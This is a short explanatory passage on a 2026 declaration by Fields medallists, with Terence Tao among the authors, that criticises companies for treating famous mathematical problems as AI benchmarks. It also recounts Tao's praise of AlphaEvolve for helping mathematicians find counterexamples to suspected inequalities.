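In mathematics, a computer can check every line of a proof without anyone learning why the theorem is true. In September 2026 Terence Tao and colleagues published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving a problem as only a stand-in for the real goal, which is for people to understand mathematics better.

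Tao thinks such tools can help people understand mathematics. In Google DeepMind's report four months earlier, he had praised AlphaEvolve for letting mathematicians quickly test whether a suspected inequality has counterexamples, which improves their intuition and helps them find proofs. People still work out the explanation themselves from the examples the program supplies.
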